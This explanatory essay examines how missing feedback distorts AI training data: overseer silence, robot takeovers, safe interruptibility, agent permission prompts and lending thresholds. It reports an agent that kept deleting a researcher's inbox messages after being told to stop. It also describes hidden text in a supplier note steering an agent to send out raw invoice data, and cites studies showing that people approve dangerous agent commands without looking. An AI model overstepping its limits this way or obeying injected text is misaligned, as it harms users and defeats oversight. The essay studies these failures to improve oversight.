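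A model can pay attention to its output and still refuse firmly. GPT-5 refused to give specifications for a pyrotechnic circuit, although o3 had answered the same prompt in full, and it offered to help with a checklist of questions for suppliers. OpenAI also kept one refusal that depends on the user's intention. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline politely, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed.

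OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has moved in a similar direction. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version was meant to cover every reason a model should refuse a request. The October 2026 version is organised around five values, including minimising harm. A list of reasons for refusing cannot anticipate every situation, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation.

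The new version still sets limits that judgement may not override. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version defines minimising harm as both respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The document also warns against too much judgement. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may therefore point out what a user could come to regret, but should leave the decision to the user.

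Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support at once, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do when the principles conflict. The 100 prompts about killing people had the same defect when used as training data, because refusing them was right under either rule. Only a question about killing weeds or computer processes could have distinguished the two rules.

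## Whether not objecting counts as approval

Somebody wrote or chose every refusal in a chatbot's training data. When robots and software agents work, by contrast, a person watches and may step in, but the log consists mostly of actions the person didn't stop. If those actions count as approved, a developer gets thousands of labels without any extra labeling work.

### What an overseer's silence shows

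The argument for counting a lack of objection as approval is that the overseer would have stepped in if the action had been bad. This holds only if the overseer was paying attention, understood the action, could have stopped it in time, and would have thought a bad action worth stopping. If any of these conditions fails, a bad action looks the same in the log as a good one.

Let p be the share of actions that are bad, and q the chance that the overseer stops a bad one. If the overseer never stops a good action, the share of bad actions among those they let pass is

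p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are bad, and each of the four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then q, the chance that the overseer stops a bad action, is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The overseer stops about 20 bad actions and misses about 30, so 3% of the actions they let pass are bad. Their silence is weak evidence that an action is acceptable, since it lowers the chance that the action is bad only from 5% to 3%. If the overseer had left the room, that chance would still be 5%. Actions that nobody stopped include both acceptable ones and bad ones that were missed, like the unreviewed posts in a moderation log.

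The timing condition can fail even when the overseer objects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A log that recorded only successful interventions would omit her objection.

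Records of successful interventions are also incomplete, because a successful intervention prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. If a robot arm swings towards a glass and nobody intervenes, a broken glass will reveal the mistake, but if someone grabs the controls, nobody finds out whether the arm would have hit it. The log can't show whether the intervention was a rescue or a false alarm, just as a bail record can't show which detained defendants would have returned to court.

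### What robots learn from a takeover

Many robots start by copying demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task through the robot's controls. The robot learns a policy, a rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. Small errors lead it into positions that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. Researchers therefore let the robot try the task while a person supervises and takes over when necessary. The takeovers provide examples for the positions where the robot has trouble.

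Suppose a robot reaches for a cup for seven seconds, then its supervisor takes over for the last three. HG-DAgger, a common method, copies only what the person did in those three seconds. Two other methods, Sirius and IWR, also copy the robot's own movements from the first seven seconds, with weights set by rules of thumb, so they treat the supervisor's silence as a form of approval. A fourth method, RLIF, treats the takeover as a sign that the robot's actions just before it were bad, so it penalises those actions and gives everything else a neutral score of zero.

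Copying a correction makes sense if the correction was good. Penalising the action just before it makes sense if people react promptly to bad actions, and copying movements that nobody stopped makes sense if people rarely let bad ones continue.

### MILE's model of when people step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that methods like HG-DAgger waste information. They reason that if the person chose not to take over, the robot's actions were "already good enough". Their method uses that information by modeling how people decide to intervene.

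They give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Most people would step in, but they would be less likely to bother if the jar were plastic. They also have to decide before they see what the robot does next, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do. In the model, the chance of a takeover is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

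As in Heckman's model, Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the number in brackets. The effort of taking over is c. Suppose the person's own action would be worth 3 points more than the robot's if the jar is glass, and half a point more if it is plastic.

| Effort of taking over | Glass jar | Plastic jar |
|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 1) | 98% take over | 31% take over |
| High (c = 3) | 50% take over | 0.6% take over |

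If a robot is moving near a glass jar and its controls are easy to use, a person's silence is good evidence that the robot is moving safely. Silence is much weaker evidence if the jar is plastic and the controls are awkward, because almost everyone then stays silent however clumsy the robot is.

The developer doesn't know these values, so MILE estimates them from behaviour. It assumes that the person would choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. Differences in value then equal differences in the logarithms of those probabilities, so the method needs no separate measure of success. MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations about the robot. Half of the training objective measures how well the networks predict whether the person took over at each moment, including all the moments when the person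 didn't, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the person's movements during takeovers.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of training, with three supervised attempts in each, while rival imitation methods made little progress. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. MILE did well in simulations too, but the simulated overseers followed MILE's own formula, so those results show only that the method works when its model of people is right.

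Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE's model of the overseer may be wrong in two ways. The model accounts for only the current situation, while a real overseer may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know accurately how the robot behaves. Someone who trusts the robot too much will stay silent when they should object, and MILE will treat that silence as satisfaction. The formula also has no term for attention, so MILE can count an overseer who is looking at a phone as satisfied.

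### When people actually take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 training runs. A person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and a model that scored how promising each position and action was.

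The robot's current action scored about as far below the best available action when people took over as when they didn't. People instead stepped in when the robot had stalled or lost ground over a number of steps. If a robot takes a bad grip at second two and struggles until second eight, the log will contain several seconds of failure that nobody stopped. Sirius may copy some of that failure, and RLIF may penalise the end of the struggle instead of the bad grip.

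The corrections were not very good either, scoring below both the reference policy's actions and people's own demonstrations. By the end of training, the robot's policy often preferred a different action that scored at least as high as the one the person had taken in the same position. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is mostly because a task can have several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A correction may therefore reflect the overseer's habits rather than an error by the robot. However, the scores come from a trained model, which may undervalue methods that rarely succeeded in its training data.

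Their own method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each action a person takes during a takeover. This creates a risk, because reinforcement learning usually credits an action with part of whatever follows it. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9 per step, the action that led to the takeover would gain 0.45, and the robot could learn to get into trouble so that someone would help. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value:

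value that guides the robot = task reward + bonus + 0.9 × (value of the next position, from task rewards alone)

The bonus applies only at the step where the person acted, so it does not reward the action before that step. When the researchers removed this restriction in simulation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

In a test, two-armed robots using Q-OIL packed a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while those using the strongest competing method never succeeded. The Q-OIL robots poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for the competing method. The evidence about how people intervene comes from only eight people, all supervising simulated tabletop tasks. People may behave differently around a real robot that could hurt them or break something expensive.

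### Letting a system decide when to ask for help

A log of takeovers is easier to interpret if a known rule started them. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, built a monitor that decides when a robot should hand control to a person:

1. Store camera images and movements from the recordings used to train the robot.
2. During a new attempt, find stored moments that look like the present one, and compare the robot's planned movements with what happened then.
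3. Hand control to the person if two checks in a row find that the scene or the planned movements don't match. Set the cut-offs using successful demonstrations that played no part in training.
4. Keep checking what the robot would do while the person works, and return control once its plans match again.
5. Add the person's part to the training data if the attempt succeeded.

The system was tested on seven tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a lidded box. Each policy made 25 attempts at each task without help. The recording times below are averages per task.

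| Training data | Success | Added recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds of takeovers chosen by the operator | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds of takeovers chosen by the monitor | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Full demonstrations mostly show the robot things it can already do, so a few minutes of corrections taught it more. Tang and Zhi suggest that the monitor did better than the operators because people kept control after the robot had recovered, which filled the data with unnecessary examples. However, operators who chose when to take over did slightly better than the monitor on towel folding and on passing a wooden potato between the robot's hands.

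The system copies only what the operator did, so it does not need to determine whether a person's silence meant approval. Its log is still selective, because it leaves out corrections from failed attempts, which might have shown where even a person's help was not enough.

A monitor can also miss slow failures. In one test, the researchers lowered an object so that the robot kept failing to grasp it, although the scene looked nearly normal. The monitor detected the failure every time because it tracked how far through the task the robot should be. Without that tracking, it detected the failure in only 30% of attempts. Q-OIL's human overseers also responded to a lack of progress.

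### Learners that change because someone interrupts them

People sometimes interrupt a robot for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns a larger reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, even though nobody wanted to discourage it from carrying boxes.

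Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table with the estimated value of each action in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the robot actually takes

The discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less. In a simplified version of the warehouse, γ is 0.9, sorting is worth 0.6, carrying is worth 1, and a shutdown is worth 0. Going outside earns nothing by itself. Q-learning gives it a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather, because carrying boxes remains the best next action even when the robot doesn't get to do it. Sarsa uses 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.45 if the two are equally common. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the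 Sarsa robot stays inside to sort boxes, while the Q-learning robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa has it after a simple change. Such a learner has no incentive to avoid the off switch or to seek it out.

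The result depends on how the log records a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong treat a shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so the log shows the robot choosing to stop. If the log instead showed the robot choosing to carry boxes and earning nothing, Q-learning would average in the zeros as well. It would value carrying at 0.5 and going outside at 0.45, so the robot would stay indoors.

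The proof also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which is a form of overlap. If someone shut it down every time it went outside, it would never learn what carrying boxes earns. Orseau and Armstrong have the robot ignore the button occasionally, with a probability that shrinks over time. Under one of their schedules, it could ignore 10% of the presses in a situation it has visited 100 times, and 1% after 10,000 visits. That would be hard to accept in a machine that can injure people. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can always get back to any situation from any other, which isn't true if it can break itself.

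Ignoring interruptions is right only if the reward already describes the task correctly, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. If people keep stopping a robot because it drops boxes, and the reward doesn't count dropped boxes, a safely interruptible robot will keep dropping them. A robot trained with RLIF would learn to avoid whatever led to the stop, but in the warehouse it would also learn to avoid rainy days. A log of button presses doesn't show whether each stop was for a mistake or for an outside reason such as rain. A fall in the number of presses doesn't prove that a robot has improved either, because the Sarsa robot gets fewer presses by staying indoors.

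### Permission prompts for software agents

A software agent can ask for permission before it acts, and a click on "allow" seems much better evidence of approval than silence. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found permission prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined.

Yan tested how well the prompts work with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing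 "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Overreaching actions that went through | Approved by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 96 of 238 | 96 |
| Model flagged actions first | 142 of 308 | 142 |
| Wrote their own rules | 148 of 245 | 133 |

Across the three groups, people had approved 371 of the 386 overreaching actions that went through, or 96%. In the first two groups this was inevitable, because none of these actions could run without a person's consent. The third group's approvals are more surprising, because its members could have ruled the actions out in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. All the private-data actions were overreaching, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable action, but 23 of the 35 people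 chose "ask". When prompted, the group approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because Yan counts an action as overreaching if the task didn't require it, even if the user might be glad of it. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Far fewer let it announce publicly that they were travelling, although 15 of the 31 people in the third group who saw that prompt agreed. An approval could mean that the user wanted the action, or that they saw no reason to object. The study used a simulation in which nobody's money or messages were at risk. Yan added people to the third group after the random assignment had ended, but the pattern was similar without them.

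Participants' earlier answers are harder to dismiss. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them how the assistant should handle examples of these actions. In the third group, 56 prompts concerned an overreaching action that the person answering had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these prompts.

### Approving without looking

Programmers see far more of these prompts than Yan's participants did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But according to Hyrax, a software vendor's blog that summarises Anthropic's figures, human testers caught only 13.6% of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous. They caught about 17% early in a session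 but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review when it published its figures, but the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

Programmers also report approving requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share who read carefully may be lower.

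Eventually, many users stop answering prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports in which coding agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had blanket approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. For instance, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports can't show how often this happens, because people don't file reports when blanket approval causes no trouble.

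Even an attentive user can miss a problem if the prompt hides what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

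The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

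Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganised that information, may have helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. The type of prompt matters a great deal to anyone who trains on the resulting log, because safe and unsafe requests would both be recorded as "approved". With the short description, 66 of the 176 approvals (37.5%) were for unsafe requests, compared with 29 of 132 (22%) when the prompt spelled out the consequence.

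### Training on approval logs

Suppose 10,000 prompts include 100 dangerous commands, and users approve 97% of all prompts but catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They approve 9,700 commands, 86 of them dangerous. The dangerous share is 0.89% among approved commands and 1% among all commands, so approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. A model that approved everything would match the users' decisions 97% of the time and let through all 100 dangerous commands.

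The rejections are not much clearer. In this example, only 14 of the 300 rejected commands were dangerous. Users rejected the other 286 for reasons the log doesn't record, perhaps because they preferred another approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach. A model trained without that distinction could learn that a harmless command is forbidden, or keep suggesting variants of a plan the user has already ruled out.

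Many logged approvals may come from a single decision. If someone clicks "always allow" once and the agent then runs 500 commands, the log may contain 500 approvals. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks steadily expand an agent's permissions, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow them again. A developer should at least record whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic reviewer allowed each action. It would also help to record what the prompt showed, how long the person took to answer and how many prompts they had already seen that day.

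Yan suggests that an agent could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals. If a user keeps allowing messages to one colleague, for example, the agent could propose a rule that covers only that colleague. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue. The two recommendations are compatible as long as the user has to confirm the rule, as Yan proposes. Even then, a tired user may confirm the rule without reading it.

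A developer can measure how reliable approvals are by adding harmless test requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic's researchers did with their testers. The share of these that users reject is an estimate of q. If users reject 30 genuinely dangerous commands and q is 13.6%, the agent probably requested about 220 in total. If users saw most of the prompts late in a session, when q is closer to 5%, the total is probably about 600. These estimates assume that real dangers are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

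Unlike refused loans, approved actions actually happen, so a developer can check their results. The developer can have someone review a random sample, without time pressure, to see which files changed or what the agent sent. Those findings make better labels than the original approval clicks. They can't show what the rejected commands would have done, but a developer can often find out by running those commands in an isolated copy of the system.

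## Models whose own refusals shape their next training data

A lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, the way a developer can test a rejected command. If a model makes the lending decisions, its refusals therefore remove cases from its next training set. When it refuses a certain kind of applicant, the retrained model refuses similar applicants again without any new evidence.

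A model that decides alone avoids the problem of unrecorded information, but a fixed cut-off leaves no overlap for applicants below it.

### Why wrong refusals outlast wrong approvals

When a lending model approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the training data, and the next model is stricter with similar people. Refusing someone who would have repaid adds nothing to the data, so retraining doesn't correct the mistake.

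Suppose a lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, so it breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. It has no records on people who recently moved to the country, 80% of whom would repay. The lender makes five trial loans and stops for good if three or fewer borrowers repay. The chance of stopping is

1 − (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) − 0.8⁵ = 0.26

so the lender shuts out a profitable group about 26% of the time.

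A group that repays only 60% of loans would pass the same test about 34% of the time. The lender would then keep lending, but after 100 loans it would very probably see a repayment rate below 70% and stop. Until then, the mistake would cost about $100 per loan. Shutting out the good group costs $100 for every applicant turned away, or $100,000 over the next 1,000 applicants, and that loss never appears in the accounts.

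A longer trial makes the lender less likely to shut out the good group by mistake. If the lender stops when fewer than 70% of borrowers have repaid at the end of the trial, it shuts out the good group about 9% of the time with 20 loans and about 3% with 50. Retraining too often makes the mistake more likely. A lender that checks after every loan, and stops as soon as the repayment rate drops below 70%, will stop if any of the first three borrowers defaults. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

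### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to work by Helmbold and colleagues (1992, 2000) about a packaging plant that has to spot bad apples by their appearance. The plant learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Spam filters have a similar problem, since people notice the junk in their inbox but may never see a genuine message that the filter removed.

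Suppose the plant has 100 candidate rules for recognising good apples, one of which is always right. If the plant found out whether each apple was good, it could follow the majority of the rules that had made no mistakes so far. Each wrong guess would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules, so the plant would make at most six mistakes. With one-sided feedback, the same method can keep making mistakes indefinitely. If 60 of the rules wrongly reject red apples, the plant doesn't taste any red apples and may never discover the error.

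A safer method is to taste every apple that at least one remaining rule classifies as good. The correct rule is never eliminated, so the plant never rejects a good apple, and each bad apple it tastes eliminates at least one rule. The plant therefore makes at most 99 mistakes, all of them approvals of bad apples.

In practice no rule is always right, so theorists compare a learner with the best rule available. The learner's regret is the number of extra mistakes it makes, compared with that rule, over T cases. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a set of rules as learnable if some method's expected regret grows more slowly than T. If regret grew as the square root of T, for example, a learner would make 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases and 1,000 in a million, so its extra error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

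In STAP, one of Helmbold and colleagues' methods, the learner tastes a random selection of the apples it predicts are bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies STAP to a system that follows a rule of thumb and consults an expert when a classifier predicts that the expert would disagree. Predictions of agreement would otherwise go unchecked, so STAP makes the system occasionally consult the expert in those cases too.

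*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any set of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting is also learnable with one-sided feedback, even if the learner makes no random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that choose the order in which they judge a fixed set of cases. A moderator with a backlog of posts could choose the order, but a lender has to judge applicants as they arrive.

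### How a fixed threshold gets stuck

Lenders usually approve everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above the break-even rate and refuse everyone else. If the predictions are perfect, no other policy earns more. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that this policy can go wrong when the predictions are based only on applicants whom an earlier threshold approved.

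One way to score a lending policy is to average d × (y − c) over applicants, where d is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and c is the break-even repayment rate. If c is 0.7, a repaid loan scores 0.3, a default scores −0.7 and a refusal scores 0. A score computed from past lending records leaves out people the old threshold excluded, because the records don't show whether they would have repaid. A new model that would lend to a profitable group among them therefore scores no better than one that would keep refusing that group.

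Some learning methods add to the problem because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If everyone the lender approves repays, the model has made no visible errors, so the threshold doesn't change. Suppose a lender starts too strict, and each retraining has at most a 1% chance of producing a model that approves anyone the previous model would have refused. After 20 retrainings, the chance that the lender has reached the best policy is at most 20%.

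Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using American credit scores and a break-even repayment rate of 70%. The bank lent to everyone above an initial score, trained a model on the repayments, and then used the model to decide who got loans. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. More lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The strict cut-offs also led to equal approval rates for Black and white applicants, so a fairness check based on approval rates would have missed the failure.

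These results show only that a threshold can get stuck. The simulated bank did well when it started out lenient, even without approving anyone at random. A lender with a smooth credit score may also infer from borrowers just above the cut-off that people just below it would repay, and lower the cut-off. The danger is greater when the refused applicants form a separate category, such as people from one region, because the lender has no similar borrowers to learn from.

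Kilbertus and colleagues recommend an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Reweighting, which failed at the invented bank, works under this policy because the lender sets the chances itself. Very small chances still make the estimates noisy. The lender can approve everyone it expects to repay and randomise only among the others.

Developers of software agents face the same choice when a failed trial wastes only computing time. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that predicts whether an agent will make any progress on a task with the skills (packages of instructions and code) it has selected. The gate cancels runs that it expects to fail. In the main test, it skipped 68% of runs and kept 61% of the total reward, but the researchers also let it learn from the results of the runs it skipped. It performed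 worse in a more realistic test without those results. Carrying out a random selection of the runs it would have skipped improved its performance but required more runs.

### Why the best threshold starts low

An exploring lender still has to decide how many bad loans to accept for the sake of learning. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the answer for one group of applicants whom the lender can't tell apart. Let n be the number of outcomes seen so far and p the share of borrowers who repaid. The value of making another loan is

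p − c + γ × [p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)]

where V is the value of the lender's position after that result and γ is the discount on later profits. The lender should stop when the whole expression is negative, and V is then zero.

The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, and the rest includes the value of what the lender would learn from making it. When the lender has seen few loan outcomes, that information can be worth more than the expected loss. Wei proves that the best cut-off for p therefore starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as the lender sees more outcomes.

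The lender that saw three repayments in five loans shows why. Suppose it knows the group repays either 80% or 60% of loans and initially considered both rates equally likely. The five results leave a 37% chance that the true rate is 80%, so the next loan would lose about $26 on average, and fifty more would lose about $1,300. But if the lender made those fifty loans and kept lending only if at least 35 were repaid, it could expect to earn about $28,600 from the next 950 applicants. If only one more person were going to apply, the lender would have no use for the information and should refuse.

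*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) extends the method to applicants with recorded features. When the features have few possible values, the lender runs a separate policy for each combination of values. With more detailed features, the lender uses a classifier to estimate the chance of repayment and refits it on resampled data to measure how uncertain the estimate is.

Even the best policy in Wei's model sometimes stops lending to a good group forever, because the lender sees no more outcomes once it stops. But a lender that cares only about its average profit over an endless future should always keep some chance of approval, because the cost of any finite number of trials averages out to zero.

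Wei also assigns refusals a value of zero because nobody can observe how much a refusal harms the applicant, though it probably does some harm. A lender that follows the formula will therefore tend to run fewer trials than it would if the formula counted applicants' losses.

### When decisions also change the applicants

Refusals can affect people's later applications as well as the lender's data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates lending in which a borrower's credit score rises by one point after a repayment and falls by one after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses therefore misses the chance to raise their score.

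Researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes the people it describes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, add missing outcomes to it. A lender in their version repeats these steps:

1. Deploy a model. Applicants respond to it, for instance because loans change their credit scores.
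2. Score every applicant and approve those above a threshold.
3. Observe repayment, but only for approved applicants.
4. Fit a new model to the latest data, and return to the first step.

If the lender could see every outcome, and the population reacted only mildly to changes in the model, this procedure would converge on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population its own use produces.

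With only approved applicants' outcomes, retraining can end as far from the right model as the settings allow. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with two types of applicant, both of whom always repay. Ten per cent of applicants have x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model predicts a repayment chance of

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

and the lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. Suppose training can set θ anywhere from 0 to 5. A higher θ raises the prediction for one type and lowers it for the other, so the best fit to the whole population is θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone and approves everyone.

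If θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender refuses every applicant with x = −1. The approved applicants all repay, so the next round of training pushes θ up to 5. The loss in this table is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over people.

| Model | Prediction for x = 1 | Prediction for x = −1 | Loss among x = 1 | Loss among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
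| Best fit, θ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After retraining, θ = 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.007 | 4.5 |

A developer who looked only at approved borrowers would see an almost perfect model, even though it refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The applicants don't react to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure. The example is contrived, since a model with an added constant could have predicted repayment for everyone, but training on the approved borrowers would not have favored that solution.

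### Training on the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' solution uses bounds. The lender knows a refused applicant's features but not the outcome, so it sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment, l and u. Let L₀ be the model's loss if the applicant would default, and Δ the amount by which the loss changes if the applicant would repay. The expected loss is L₀ plus the chance of repayment times Δ, so it is highest at either l or u. Training uses a smooth formula that is always above this maximum:

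worst-case loss = L₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Training uses the real outcomes of approved applicants. For a refused applicant, the formula has the same effect as assuming a repayment chance between the limits l and u, closer to whichever limit gives the model's current prediction a worse score. If the limits are 16% and 24% and the model predicts 30%, the assumed chance is slightly over 20%.

If the lender knows nothing, l is 0 and u is 100%, and the formula pulls predictions for refused applicants towards 50%. In the example with two types of applicant, one round of training would then set θ to about 0.1 instead of 5. That is close to the right model, but the lender would still refuse the same 90% of applicants, with a predicted chance of 47%. The method limits how wrong the predictions can get, but it doesn't lead the lender to approve any of the applicants whose repayments would correct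 those predictions.

The researchers prove a limit on how far the model can end up from the stable one, provided that retraining on every outcome would have converged. For example, if each round with full data would halve the distance and missing outcomes add at most 0.1 per round, the model ends up within 0.1 / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, of the stable one. The limit is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about them.

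The lender can narrow the range between l and u for a refused applicant by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment. Suppose this chance changes by at most L per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If L is 0.15 and approved applicants half a unit away repay 60% of the time, the refused applicant's chance is between 52.5% and 67.5%. Each new kind of borrower the lender approves can narrow the range for others.

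Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Loans raised the scores of borrowers who were more likely than not to repay and lowered the scores of other borrowers. Training also penalised differences between Black and white applicants' predicted scores. By the end, the average limits for refused applicants were 16% and 24%, and the model performed almost as well as one trained on every outcome. A model trained only on approved applicants did worse, and pooling the last three rounds of their data barely helped.

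The method's advantage over others was smaller when the population reacted more strongly to the model. When the reaction was stronger, Chang and Wiens's correction for untested patients, adapted to lending, also performed as well as a model trained on every outcome, although its parameters were further from the stable model's. How close a model is to the stable model is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it predicts.

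Valdrighi and colleagues also gave the method the true value of L in their main test. A lender with a fixed threshold can't learn L from approved applicants, because repayment might drop sharply just below the cut-off. To estimate L, the team simulated approving 2,000 applicants at random and got 0.287, when the true value was 0.15. Using this cautious estimate barely affected performance, but moved the model further from the stable one. An expert could instead supply a safe upper limit on L. Without such an expert, the method needs a little exploration first, although it is meant as an alternative to exploration.

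### Fairness that appears only among the approved

A lender that measures fairness from its own approvals can conclude that it treats groups equally when it doesn't. Suppose 800 men and 800 women would repay a loan, and the lender approves 720 of these men (90%) and 400 of these women (50%). The lender knows who is creditworthy only among the people it approved, so in its records the approval rate for creditworthy applicants is 100% for both sexes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap measured this way is always zero.

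The paper's algorithm, SELLF, predicts outcomes for refused applicants and includes these predictions in the fairness measure. Because the predictions can be more accurate for some groups than for others, SELLF also penalises policies whose refused applicants differ too much from previously approved ones. The penalty encourages the lender to approve some risky applicants from groups it knows little about.

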